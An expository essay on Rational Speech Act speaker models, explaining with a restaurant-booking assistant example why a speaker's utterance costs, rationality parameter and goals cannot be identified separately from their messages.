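# Why a speaker's costs, rationality and goals cannot be read separately from their messages

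## How a model of the speaker is used to infer a goal

An inverse speaker model is a statistical method for inferring what a person wants from the words they chose. It is built on a speaker model, which gives the probability that a person with a particular goal would send each of the messages open to them. Given the actual message, Bayes' rule then raises the probability of goals that made it likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Psychologists and linguists devised these models to explain how listeners understand more than a sentence literally means. Computer scientists have since applied them to AI assistants and robots, whose users rarely state everything they want.

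Suppose a user asks an assistant to "book a table". The user may need nothing more (goal A), or may also need step-free access (goal B). A user with goal B could have sent a longer message, "book a table with step-free access", which would be false of a user with goal A. If the assistant receives the short message, the user may have left out step-free access because they don't need it, because they find it tiresome to mention yet again, or because they typed the request without much thought for the wording. How much can a listener infer from messages about what a speaker wants when nobody knows how much effort speaking takes them or how carefully they choose their words?

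### The speaker model, term by term

The model starts with an imagined literal listener. This listener takes a message at face value, discards any goal of which the message is false, and otherwise keeps whatever beliefs they had before. With g for a goal and u for a message (an "utterance"):

L(g | u) ∝ P(g) if u is true of g, and 0 otherwise

Here P(g) is the prior probability of the goal, and ∝ means "proportional to", so we rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose one user in five needs step-free access, so that P(B) = 0.2. The literal listener is certain of B after reading the long message. The short message is true of both kinds of user, so after reading it the literal listener still assigns 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B.

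A speaker wants the listener to get the goal right, and message value measures how well a message does that job:

V(u, g) = log L(g | u)

The best possible value is 0, which the long message reaches for a user with goal B, since log 1 = 0. For the same user, the short message has a value of log 0.2, about −1.61 in natural logarithms. For a user with goal A, the short message has a value of log 0.8, about −0.22, and the long message has a value of minus infinity because it is false. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) derives the logarithm from the aim of bringing the listener's beliefs as close as possible to the speaker's. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a speaker who is certain of their own goal, that divergence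 is −log L(g | u), so minimizing it is the same as maximizing V.

The model also subtracts an utterance cost, C(u), which is what the speaker loses by producing a message, measured in the same units as message value. The relevant cost in comparing two messages is ΔC, the extra cost of the longer one.

What remains is a rule for choosing. The model does not assume that people always pick the message with the highest net value, only that better messages are more likely:

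P(u | g) ∝ exp(α[V(u, g) − C(u)])

The rationality parameter α sets how strongly a speaker favors messages with higher net value. According to *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (Grusdt, Lassiter and Franke, 2021), a speaker with α = 0 chooses at random among the true messages, while one with an extremely large α sends only the best. Whatever α is, the speaker never sends a false message, because its value is minus infinity. In this example, a user with goal A therefore always sends the short message.

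Multiplying out the exponential gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate with. Each message u has weight L(g | u)^α × exp(−αC(u)), and the speaker chooses it with probability proportional to that weight. When α = 1 and every message has zero cost, the weight is the probability that a literal listener would recover the goal g from u.

### From the message back to the goal

The listener who interests us, here the assistant, hears a message and applies Bayes' rule to the speaker model:

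P(g | u) ∝ P(u | g) × P(g)

If α = 1 and ΔC = 0, the long message has weight 1 for a user with goal B and the short one has weight 0.2, so the user sends the short message with probability 0.2 / 1.2, or 0.167. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users have goal A, and all of them send the short message. The other 200 have goal B, and about 33 of them send it. Of the roughly 833 people who write only "book a table", 33 need step-free access, which is 4%. Hearing the short message therefore lowers the probability of B from 20% to 4%.

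The fivefold drop is, in a sense, something the assistant has learned about its user. But its size comes entirely from the 0.167, which nobody observed and which follows from setting α to 1 and ΔC to 0. If the longer message is costly enough, nearly everyone with goal B will send the short one too, and the assistant should stay close to its original 20%.

The literal listener's prior beliefs are also a modelling choice. The calculation above gave that listener the same prior beliefs as the assistant, as Grusdt and colleagues do. Scontras and colleagues by default have the literal listener treat every possibility as equally likely. In that version, a user with goal B sends the short message a third of the time, and the probability of B falls only to about 8%. The two versions make different assumptions about the audience the speaker has in mind, and neither is a mistake.

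### Origins in the study of conversation

Before these models existed, the philosopher Paul Grice argued that talking is a form of rational action. A cooperative speaker tries to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and a listener who assumes this can reason from the words back to the intention. In a review of the field, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, Goodman and Frank (2016) note that Grice's maxims proved hard to formalise and yielded only qualitative predictions. They describe the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which replaces the maxims with a single quantity for the speaker to maximise. RSA is a family of models in which speakers reason about listeners and listeners about speakers, with the literal listener at the bottom to stop the regress. Grice's maxims of truth, informativeness and economy correspond to the model's ban on false messages,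 its value term and its cost term.

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the first version of the model. In its game, a speaker must pick out one of several objects with a single word. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The word fits two of the objects, but a speaker who meant the blue circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. As in the restaurant example, the speaker's choice not to use a more specific message is evidence of what they meant. With α = 1, no costs and no prior reason to favour either object, the model gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

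Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online. Some bet on which word a speaker would use, and others bet on which object a speaker meant. A third group judged which object was likely to be talked about, and the model used these judgments as its prior. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets.

That result is good evidence about how people interpret each other in small, simple games. It is weaker evidence about how speakers behave outside those games, and an assistant has to understand that behavior to infer what its user really needs. Goodman and Frank write that most later work tested listeners, and that the "rational" in the model's name describes what listeners assume about speakers, perhaps optimistically. Real speakers work under time pressure, and they often say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would have been enough.

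### Assistants that use the same structure

The same approach can be used to build an assistant by replacing the object in the game with the user's preferences. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) did this for flight booking in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. Their system assigns a higher probability to preferences that would make the user's phrasing more likely. Asking for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the expensive one reveals that the airline matters more to the user than the high price does. In the speaker model, users choose their words both to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences for later bookings. On requests that paired volunteers wrote to each other in a booking game, the full model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated language only as a description of the action wanted.

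*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) handles unstated wishes more directly. Its assistant watches what a person does as well as what they say. In one household task, the person puts three plates on a table and then asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant has to work out how many to bring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reason that long utterances are costly, so people will give only a summary of their plan. Their simulated speaker picks a random handful of the important steps, up to a fixed maximum, and a language model turns those steps into a sentence. They do not put a cost term in an exponential.

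The difference affects what silence means. If the speaker has many steps in mind and a low limit on how many to mention, most steps go unmentioned whether or not the speaker wants help with them, so an omission is weak evidence about what the speaker wants. In the restaurant example, by contrast, where speaking had no cost and α = 1, an omission cut the probability of a need by a factor of five. An assistant's designers largely decide how much an omission counts before anyone uses the assistant.

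### Too little data, non-identifiability and misspecification

An assistant can infer the wrong goal for different reasons, which people often confuse even though they need different remedies. The most familiar reason is too little data. The 0.167 is meant to be the rate at which users with goal B send the short message. A developer could check it by collecting requests from people known to need step-free access, and would get a much better estimate from ten thousand requests than from ten.

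Sometimes more data of the same kind would not help. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) treats identifiability as a question to settle before estimation. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the kind we have would tell us its value. *Identification* (Dufour and Hsiao, 2007) gives the formal version. Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every possible observation. A parameter is identifiable if all observationally equivalent settings give it the same value.

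Their example is a quantity whose average equals μ₁ − μ₂. Enough measurements will establish that the difference is, say, 3, but never whether μ₁ and μ₂ are 7 and 4 or 5 and 2, because both pairs predict the same measurements. Speaker models can have the same problem, because α, cost and the goal all appear in one exponential, where a change in one can offset a change in another.

Bayes' rule does not solve this problem, even though it always returns an answer. Dufour and Hsiao explain that a proper prior guarantees a proper posterior whether or not the data are informative about the parameter. If two settings are observationally equivalent and one was twice as probable as the other beforehand, it will still be twice as probable afterwards, however many messages arrive.

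A speaker model is misspecified if it differs from how the speaker actually chooses messages. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study misspecification in the broader problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour, and they do not expect any realistic model of human behaviour to be free of it. A misspecified model can be perfectly identifiable and based on a great deal of data, and still give the wrong answer with high confidence. If half of the users with goal B send the short message, the probability of goal B given that message is 11%, but an assistant that assumes the proportion is 0.167 will infer 4% every time.

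Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared robots that assume a person is deliberately teaching them with robots that read the person literally. They proved that the literal reading is more robust when the assumption about the person may be wrong. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) gives a linguistic example. The speaker's "horizon" is the number of the listener's future choices that the speaker has in mind. A listener that assumes too long a horizon generalises too far from the speaker's words and does worse than a literal listener.

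The penalty was milder when *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on people. Its 99 participants played guides to mushroom foragers and sent 2,772 messages, each either an instruction to pick a particular mushroom or a description of what makes mushrooms good or bad. Each simulated listener's score was the average reward it would earn on future choices. The literal listener, which had no model of the speaker, scored 0.79. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon scored 0.83 and 0.91, so even a crude speaker model helped. A listener that inferred the horizon along with the preferences scored 0.94, very slightly better than one told the horizon the experimenters had set.

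Inferring an unknown quantity instead of assuming it can correct misspecification only if the messages carry separate evidence of that quantity. In this case they did, because people with one mushroom patch in mind mostly gave instructions, while people thinking further ahead mostly gave descriptions. Sumers and colleagues had more difficulty with rationality. Their model has one rationality parameter for the speaker and another for the listener whom the speaker imagines, and varying both at once raised identifiability problems. They therefore fixed the listener's at 3 and varied only the speaker's. Economists call this a normalisation, meaning that the researcher sets a value by convention because the data cannot determine it. In the restaurant example, the words "book a table" give no separate evidence of how much effort the user would have needed to write the longer message.

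## What "cost" and "rationality" stand for in a speaker model

Evidence about that effort has to come from somewhere other than the request, and where to look depends on the kind of effort, which the formula doesn't specify. It assigns a number, C(u), to each message and a number, α, to each speaker, and researchers have interpreted both in very different ways.

### What researchers have counted as cost

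Modelers most often measure a message's cost by counting its words. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, describe costly utterances as ones that take time or effort to produce. They remain "largely agnostic" about what sets the cost and assume only that it rises with the number of words. Anyone can count words without watching the speaker choose between messages. Typing time is nearly as easy to measure. A developer could have people copy out "book a table" and a longer request, and log their keystrokes.

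Neither measurement comes in units of message value, so the modeller must choose how much log probability a word is worth, and counting words more carefully wouldn't settle that choice. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (2020) uses a cost proportional to length, with the rate fixed at 1, 0.01 or 0.0001 in different versions of its speaker. The versions differ in how they search for a good message, so these rates are engineering choices rather than estimates of human effort. The rate still matters in the restaurant example, where "with step-free access" adds three words. With α = 1 and a rate of 1 per word, a user who needs step-free access (goal B) sends the short message 80% of the time, and an assistant that receives it should put the probability of goal B at about 17%. At 0.01 per word, the assistant should put the probability of goal B at 4%.

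A physical model of the speaker's body has the same problem. *Sketching With Your Voice* (2024) models how people imitate sounds, such as a jackhammer, with their voices. It calculates an imitation's cost from a simulated vocal tract, and the cost is higher if the tract's settings change quickly or spend a long time at their extremes. This ranks the imitations by effort without any data on which ones people choose. Comparing that effort with message value still requires a constant of proportionality.

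Social risk has also served as a cost. In *Tiptoeing around it*, Gates, Veuthey and colleagues invented a world in which calling someone a "blue person" might cause offence (for other participants the risky word was "green"). When a scene contained an orange person and a blue person, and the speaker mentioned only "the person", 86% of participants took the speaker to mean the blue one. A speaker who meant the orange person could have named the color safely, so avoiding color words suggested the blue person. Gates and colleagues knew which word was risky because they had made it so. Outside a laboratory, researchers could ask people to rate how awkward a phrase would be to say, but they would face the same problem of converting the ratings into units of message value.

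The difficulty of finding the words is the hardest cost to measure independently. *Rational Communication Shapes Morphological Composition* (2026) estimates the cost of a morpheme, the smallest meaningful part of a word, from its frequency, its length and the complexity of its sounds. The frequencies come from a corpus, which records what other speakers chose, so they are independent of this user's choices but not of speakers' choices in general.

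The same is true of surprisal, the negative log probability of a phrase in its context, which researchers usually estimate with a language model. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) took 309 sentences from recorded conversations, cut each one after its main verb, and had GPT-4o write other endings with the same meaning. The speaker's own ending had the lowest surprisal of the set 53.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% expected by chance. It was the shortest 28.6% of the time. In a second analysis, which compared pairs of equivalent endings, length had no effect on which one people used.

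This is a reason not to treat word count as the natural measure of a speaker's effort. Surprisal may not measure effort either. Utting and colleagues discuss a theory that common phrases are well-practised routines and that departing from them takes mental control. That may be right, but a score for how usual a phrase is would predict people's wording even if unusual phrases were no harder to produce. The study also held the meaning fixed, so its speakers chose how to say something, not whether to mention it.

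### Effort and habit

A user might write "book a table" because writing more takes effort, or because that phrase comes to mind. In *Utterance costs and utterance priors*, the linguist Michael Franke proposes treating these two reasons differently. An economic cost covers the effort of producing a message. It is C(u) in the standard rule, exp(α[V(u, g) − C(u)]), where α multiplies the cost.

A salience prior, S(u), is the speaker's inclination towards a message before they consider how well it serves their goal. It stands outside the exponential, where α doesn't touch it:

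P(u | g) ∝ S(u) × exp(αV(u, g))

Franke reasons that a perfectly rational speaker would never pick the more laborious of two equally good messages, so sensitivity to effort should grow with α. There is no similar reason to expect a more rational speaker to be more attached to whatever comes to mind first. He calls this distinction speculative. Setting S(u) proportional to exp(−αC(u)) turns the salience formula into the standard one, so at any single value of α, a salience prior explains every pattern of choices that a cost can explain, and does so exactly as well. Observing the speaker with other goals doesn't help tell them apart, because the extra factor depends only on the message.

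The two formulas come apart when α changes and C(u) and S(u) stay as they were. Suppose the longer restaurant request has an extra cost ΔC of 2, or alternatively that the short request is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to come to mind. A user with goal B then sends the short message at these rates:

| α | Extra words are a cost | Short message comes to mind first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 88% |
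| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 76% | 6% |

Mentioning step-free access improves a message's value by 1.61, less than its cost of 2. A higher α means that users weigh their options more sharply, so a user who counts this cost leaves out step-free access more often. A user who leaves it out only from habit overcomes the habit as α rises. If an assistant learns that a user has become more careful, it should therefore expect more omissions if cost explains them and almost none if habit does.

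The name a modeller gives a term doesn't determine whether it is an economic cost or a salience prior. Gates and colleagues include an "utterance prior" that favors shorter messages, but it is an economic cost in Franke's terms because they place it inside the logarithm that their rationality parameter multiplies. Surprisal used as a cost gives each message a factor of p(u)^α, where p(u) is its probability in context. At α = 1, this factor is a salience prior equal to p(u). *Rational Communication Shapes Morphological Composition* weights informativeness and cost separately, so its cost term behaves like an economic cost if the two weights rise together and like a salience prior if only the weight on informativeness rises.

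### Messages the speaker never thought of

Some users would gladly mention step-free access but don't think of it. The same formula can describe them if we let the cost of the longer message grow without limit. The message's weight, L(g | u)^α × exp(−αC(u)), then shrinks to zero for any α above 0, and the speaker behaves as if the message did not exist. An assistant therefore learns nothing about step-free access from the short request.

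What a listener can infer from an unsent message can therefore depend on whether the speaker could have sent it. In *That's what she (could have) said*, Bergen, Goodman and Levy (2012) had 40 people play a game in which a speaker had to communicate either a pyramid or a cube by sending either a triangle or an "alien" symbol that resembled neither object. Listeners took the symbol to mean the cube every time, since a speaker who meant the pyramid could have sent the triangle. If the triangle had not been available, listeners could not have worked out from the symbol which object the speaker meant.

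In that game, both players could see the full set of messages. An assistant's designers have to guess which messages their users considered, and Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have not settled on a best way to choose this set. They ask that the set at least plausibly represent the decision as the speaker or listener sees it, which may mean including the option of saying nothing. This standard is sensible, but designers can easily list phrases that seem obvious to them and that users may not have considered.

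A very high cost has almost the same effect as an infinite one until the listener becomes much less likely to guess the speaker's goal. With α = 1 and ΔC = 5, a user with goal B omits step-free access 97% of the time. If only one user in 10,000 needed it, a literal listener would almost never guess it, and the same user, at the same cost, would omit it less than 2% of the time. A user who never thought of mentioning it would still leave it out. A high cost and a failure to think of the message also differ at α = 0, where every finite cost drops out of the formula and the speaker picks at random from the true messages. A message that never came to mind can't be picked even at random, so a salience prior of zero describes it more accurately than a cost does.

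### What α measures

The simplest reading of α is that it measures noise. On this reading, a speaker with a low α is distracted or hasn't compared the options, and so often sends something other than the best message. But the model rules out false messages at every value of α, so it can't predict mistakes like typing "book a cable" instead of "book a table".

Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, derive α from a trade-off instead. They show that the standard speaker is the one who maximizes

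H(u | g) + α × E[V(u, g) − C(u)]

The first term is conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the message remains to someone who already knows the goal. It is highest when the speaker picks messages at random. The second term is α times the average net value of the speaker's messages. Setting the derivative for each message to zero gives log P(u | g) = α[V(u, g) − C(u)] plus a constant for each goal, which is the speaker model again. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret choosing at random as effortless and selecting words precisely as taking effort. On this reading, a speaker has a low α because careful selection was worth less to them than the effort it took, not because they made a mistake. Effort then enters the model in two places, with C(u) representing the work of producing a message and α the work of choosing one.

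They use this trade-off to study a speaker and listener who reason about each other repeatedly. Each round raises the total (the speaker's entropy plus α times the average net value) or leaves it unchanged, but the average net value can fall. Where the process ends up depends on α. Their simplest case has K equally likely goals and K messages without cost, and every message applies at least slightly to every goal. If the speaker chooses messages at random, the entropy is log K. The listener can only guess, so the average value is −log K and the total is (1 − α) log K. If the speaker uses a separate message for each goal, the entropy is 0 and the listener always understands, so the total is 0. Random messages are therefore optimal when α is below 1, and perfectly informative ones when it is above 1.

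When messages have costs, a speaker whose α is below 1 still conveys nothing at the optimum. Whatever their goal, they send each message with probability proportional to exp(−αC(u)), so low-cost messages are common and a listener learns only which messages have low costs. The value of α at which informative messages become worthwhile may also rise above 1. If the cost of a message depends on the goal behind it, however, the speaker may start to be informative at a lower α.

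An assistant can still learn from users with an α below 1. The result describes the best that speaker and listener can reach through unlimited rounds of reasoning, and it assumes that no message is strictly false. Neither condition holds in the restaurant example, where the short request lowers the probability of goal B from 20% to about 7% with α = 0.5 and no costs.

The same analysis shows an odd consequence of modelling low effort as randomness. In one game, the speaker describes one of three faces with the words "hat", "glasses" and "mustache", and Zaslavsky and colleagues add a fourth word, "friend", that fits every face. At α = 0.5 and after repeated reasoning, the standard speaker chooses almost evenly among the available words. A modified model replaces the conditional entropy with a penalty on how much the messages reveal about the goal, and its speaker says "friend" every time.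 That seems closer to how people write when they aren't trying. A careless user probably always types "book a table", rather than randomly adding a request for step-free access half the time.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared both models with people's guesses about which face a speaker meant. The standard model did best with α = 0.9 and one round of reasoning (correlation 0.98), and the modified model did best with α = 1.2 and five rounds (correlation 0.97). So the best α for the same guesses was below the supposedly critical value in the standard model and above it in the modified one.

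Results like this support the view of Scontras and colleagues that the value of α is "generally not directly theoretically interpretable". A modeller can base costs on word length and salience on corpus frequency, but has no comparable guide for α. It is also hard to manipulate in an experiment, because telling participants that a speaker is more or less rational may prompt unintended inferences. Researchers instead fit α to the data, and most published values lie between 0 and 20. Gates and colleagues searched from 1 to 20 and found a best fit of 20, so the upper limit of the search may have determined the value as much as the participants did. A fitted α also depends on the units of value and cost, so comparing two conditions within one model is safer than comparing values across studies.

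### Four hard cases

If "high cost" and "low rationality" describe people and not just equations, we should be able to use them to predict how a person would behave if their circumstances changed. This works better in some cases than in others.

An experienced user, tired at the end of a long day, may leave out a phrase they know would get them the right table. If tiredness makes each word take more effort, we should give the message a higher cost and expect shorter requests. If it makes the user less careful in choosing, we should lower α and expect erratic requests, some of them longer than necessary. In the standard model with no costs, a low α can never make a user with goal B omit step-free access more than half the time, so a higher rate would suggest cost or habit. But in the modified model of Zaslavsky and colleagues, a low α can produce the same short request every time, so a high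 rate of omission no longer rules out low rationality. The formula also separates choosing a message from saying it more neatly than psychology does. Utting and colleagues trace production costs to memory retrieval, advance planning and time pressure, all of which could affect both. So even when we know whether the user's requests have become shorter or more erratic, whether we call the cause cost or rationality depends on the model.

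A second-language speaker may not know the phrase "step-free access", may take a while to recall it, or may recall the wrong phrase. Not knowing it amounts to an infinite cost, and slow recall to a high finite one. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, represent wrong recall with fidelity, a parameter separate from both α and the cost of adding words. With a fidelity of 0.9, the speaker's message comes out close to its usual form nine times in ten, and otherwise as something unrelated. A speaker with a low α makes fewer bad choices as the choices become more damaging, whereas low fidelity produces the same share of slips however much is at stake. A vocabulary test or a timed naming task would show, independently of the model, what the person knows and how quickly they can retrieve it. Listeners seem to make some allowance for these difficulties. In research that Wu and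 Cai review, people attributed a non-native speaker's omission to inability about twice as often as a native speaker's.

**A user who types on a phone** is the clearest case of high cost. The extra seconds are measurable, and the same person with the same wish could write the request again at a keyboard. If the missing details come back, typing effort is a good explanation for their absence. But a phone changes more than typing speed. Predictive text may offer "a table" as soon as the user has typed "book", which makes the short message more salient as well as easier to write. People also use phones while walking or talking to someone else, so they may be distracted. A comparison of devices would show that the phone made the difference, but not that typing effort was the only reason.

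**A user who holds back out of embarrassment.** Gates and colleagues describe the risk of offence as a social cost, but their model represents it as a second goal, weighted by how much the speaker cares about avoiding the risky word. For a speaker with a given weight, the two descriptions are equivalent. Adding a bonus of b to the score of every message without the word gives the same probabilities as subtracting b from the score of every message with it, because the two sets of scores differ only by a constant, which cancels when we convert scores into probabilities.

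The difference between a high cost and a different goal still matters to the user. One person finds "step-free access" awkward to say but would be glad if the assistant understood, so they can ask for "somewhere easy to get into" and lose nothing. Another doesn't want the assistant to know about the need at all, so a euphemism the assistant understands is as bad as the plain phrase. If the assistant offered a step-free table unprompted, the first person would be relieved and the second would find it intrusive. A goal includes what the speaker wants the listener to know, so the first person has a high cost and the second has a different goal. Modeling the second person's reluctance as a cost on particular words would mean changing that cost whenever the context changed what the words revealed.

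## Which combinations predict the same messages

In the speaker model, a high cost can predict the same messages as a different goal. Many other combinations of costs, rationality and goals are interchangeable in this way. Some differ only in their units, which is harmless, but others have quite different goals.

Log-odds make the trades easy to see. Dividing the probability of one message by the probability of another cancels the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and taking the logarithm undoes the exponential:

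log [P(long | g) / P(short | g)] = α(ΔV − ΔC)

Here ΔV is the extra value of the long message for goal g. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two messages are equally likely, and log-odds of 1 mean that the long message is about 2.7 times as likely as the short one. If the speaker has K messages, comparing each other message with the shortest gives K − 1 log-odds, which determine all K probabilities. For one speaker with one goal, two settings of the model are observationally equivalent if they give the same K − 1 log-odds.

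### Changing the zero and the unit

Adding the same amount to the cost of every message doesn't change which messages are predicted, because ΔC stays the same. *On the Optimality of Vagueness* (2020), which studies speakers' use of words like "around", proves this for softmax, the general name for this kind of exponential choice rule. Cost therefore has no natural zero. For example, opening the booking app takes the same effort whichever request the user then types, so that effort doesn't affect which request they choose. If they can also say nothing, the effort does matter, because it adds to the cost of every request but not to the cost of silence.

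This freedom can make two seemingly different measures of cost equivalent. In Wu and Cai's model, each descriptor the speaker adds lowers the utterance's prior probability by a constant factor. The utterance's surprisal is therefore a constant plus a fixed amount per descriptor. The constant doesn't affect the predictions, so in that model a cost based on length and a cost based on surprisal predict identical messages.

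Multiplying all values and costs by a positive number k, and dividing α by k, changes nothing either:

(α/k)[kV − kC] = α[V − C]

The standard RSA speaker doesn't have this second ambiguity, because its message value V is measured in a fixed unit, the nat (the unit of information used with natural logarithms). For a user who needs step-free access (goal B), the long request is worth 1.61 nats more than the short one, and a modeller can't rescale that difference to 3.22. Because V has a definite size, α and C can have definite sizes too.

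This way around the problem depends on knowing which literal listener the speaker has in mind. If that listener initially considers goals A and B equally likely, the long request gains only log 2 = 0.69 nats. A modeller who uses 0.69 where the speaker uses 1.61 needs an α about 2.3 times as large, and a ΔC smaller by the same factor, to predict the same choices by users with goal B.

The escape fails when the strength of the goal is unknown. Suppose a weight w measures how much the user cares about being understood on this point, so that V(u, g) = w × log L(g | u). One user needs step-free access badly (w = 3), finds it very tiresome to mention (ΔC = 4.5) and chooses words loosely (α = 1). Another wants it less (w = 1), finds it less tiresome to mention (ΔC = 1.5) and chooses words carefully (α = 3). Both have log-odds of 0.33, so both mention step-free access 58% of the time. The same ambiguity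 affects an assistant that infers rewards from language, such as the flight-booking system of Lin, Fried and colleagues, unless its designers fix the size of the rewards.

### Any goal fits if costs are unrestricted

Now let the modeller choose the cost of each message freely. Take one speaker with one fixed goal, and let p(u) be the exact share of the time they send each message. Pick any other goal g′ and any positive α′, and set

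C′(u) = V(u, g′) − (1/α′) log p(u)

Substituting this into the speaker model gives

α′[V(u, g′) − C′(u)] = log p(u), and so P(u | g′) = exp(log p(u)) = p(u)

The probabilities already add up to 1, so they need no rescaling and the fit is exact. Some of these costs may be negative, whereas Zaslavsky and colleagues require costs of zero or more. If the set of messages is finite, adding a large enough constant to every cost meets that requirement without changing any prediction.

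Consider a regular customer who always has the same wish and mentions step-free access in 40% of their bookings. The log-odds are log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. All of these settings reproduce them:

| Strength of the wish (w) | α | Extra cost of mentioning it (ΔC) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 5.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.01 |

Even a customer who doesn't care whether the assistant understands (w = 0) fits, with a ΔC of 0.81 or 0.20. With more bookings, we could measure the 40% more precisely, but every row would still match it.

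The result requires the speaker to send every message at least occasionally, because log p(u) is minus infinity for a message they never send. It also requires the value V(u, g′) to be finite, which is why literal truth can still rule goals out. For example, a single long request rules out goal A (no need for step-free access) whatever the costs, while the short request rules out no goals.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) proves that a probability distribution without zeros determines the scores inside a softmax up to an added constant. So for each choice of goal and α, the formula gives the only relative costs that fit the speaker. Evidence that these costs are absurd would count against that choice of goal and α, but it has to come from outside the messages, for example from timing the extra words with a stopwatch and finding that they take two seconds.

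Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same freedom. They study people who make a series of choices by a softmax rule, and show that the logarithm of each choice's probability can stand in for the unknown reward. This substitute gives the correct difference in total reward between two ways of behaving, even though the reward itself has not been identified. The corresponding speaker has no goal (V = 0), α = 1 and a cost for each message equal to its surprisal, −log p(u), so the costs alone reproduce the probability of each message.

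Predicting the message is enough for some purposes. A predictive keyboard only has to predict which request the user is likely to type, and all the equivalent settings give the same prediction. But an assistant that chooses a restaurant has to work out how much of the user's preference for the short request comes from what they want and how much from the effort of making a longer one, and the settings differ in how they divide the two.

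### What restrictions on cost buy

The weakest restriction worth adding to rule out implausible costs in the table above is that the longer request costs at least as much as the shorter one. Then α(ΔV − ΔC) can be positive only if ΔV is positive, so a user who writes the longer request more than half the time must gain something from being understood. A user who usually leaves the detail out could still have a wish of any strength, since a high enough cost would outweigh it.

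A stronger restriction makes cost proportional to length, as *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* does for its speakers. If each extra word costs c, the log-odds of a message with n more words than the shortest are

αΔV − αcn

For each candidate goal we know ΔV and n, which leaves two unknowns, α and c. K messages give K − 1 log-odds to match, each of which is one equation. With two messages there is one equation, so every goal fits with a range of values for α and c. With three messages there are two equations, and a wrong goal will usually still have an exact solution, though we can reject it if α or c comes out negative. With four or more messages there are more equations than unknowns, so a wrong goal generally doesn't fit them all, while the true goal still does.

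Suppose a speaker has four possible messages and two candidate goals, with these gains over the shortest message:

| Extra words | Gain in value, goal 1 (nats) | Gain in value, goal 2 (nats) | Speaker's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Goal 1 matches all three log-odds with α = 2 and c = 0.3. Goal 2 matches the first two rows with α = 1 and c = 0.2, but then predicts 2.4 in the last row instead of 1.8. No other values of α and c make goal 2 match all three rows, so unlimited data would rule it out.

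Limited data might not distinguish goal 2 from goal 1. With the best-fitting values for goal 2, an α of about 1.7 and a c of about 0.7, the predicted share for each message is within about four percentage points of the truth. An assistant would need roughly 300 messages, on average, before the evidence favoured goal 1 by 20 to 1, and few users make the same request that often. Counting equations shows that a goal is testable in principle, but in practice the assistant may again have too little data.

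Some goals stay equivalent however many messages the speaker has. This happens if the values under one goal are a rescaled version of the values under the other, plus a constant, plus some amount per word:

V(u, g′) = aV(u, g) + b + d × length(u), with a > 0

Replacing α with α/a and c with ac + d then reproduces every log-odds. The most important case for an assistant is when two wishes differ only in strength, so that b and d are zero and a is the ratio of their weights. A strong wish with a high cost per word and a low α predicts the same messages as a mild wish with a low cost per word and a high α. Adding more messages to the set doesn't help distinguish them. If we restrict costs to be proportional, we can infer what the user wants but not how badly they want it.

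### Speakers whose goals we already know

The problem becomes much easier if we observe the same speaker, or similar speakers, with different known goals. An experimenter can arrange this by telling participants what to communicate. We then need no restriction on costs, provided that costs and α stay the same across goals.

Suppose the longer message gains 1.0 nat of value under one goal and 0.2 under another. Speakers with the first goal send it 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1.0, and speakers with the second send it 35% of the time, which is log-odds of −0.6. The model gives two equations:

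α(1.0 − ΔC) = 1.0

α(0.2 − ΔC) = −0.6

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the cost and leaves 0.8α = 1.6, so α = 2. Substituting this into either equation gives ΔC = 0.5. A third known goal would test the model, because the same values of α and ΔC would have to fit it too.

The subtraction removes the cost because the cost depends on the message and not on the goal. It removes a salience prior for the same reason, so α = 2 is right whether effort or habit explains the remaining preference for the short message. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) has an economic model with the same feature. People in the model lean towards options they often encounter and options they usually choose, and neither tendency depends directly on their present circumstances. Comparing the odds of two options across two sets of circumstances therefore leaves only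 the change in their relative usefulness. Engh needs another kind of observation, such as the arrival of a new product, to separate the two tendencies.

The method needs goals that differ enough in how much they reward the longer message. With 100 messages under each goal, the standard error of α in this example is about 0.4. If the two gains had differed by only 0.1 nat, with similar choice rates, the standard error would have been about 3, far too large to tell whether the speaker was careless or highly consistent.

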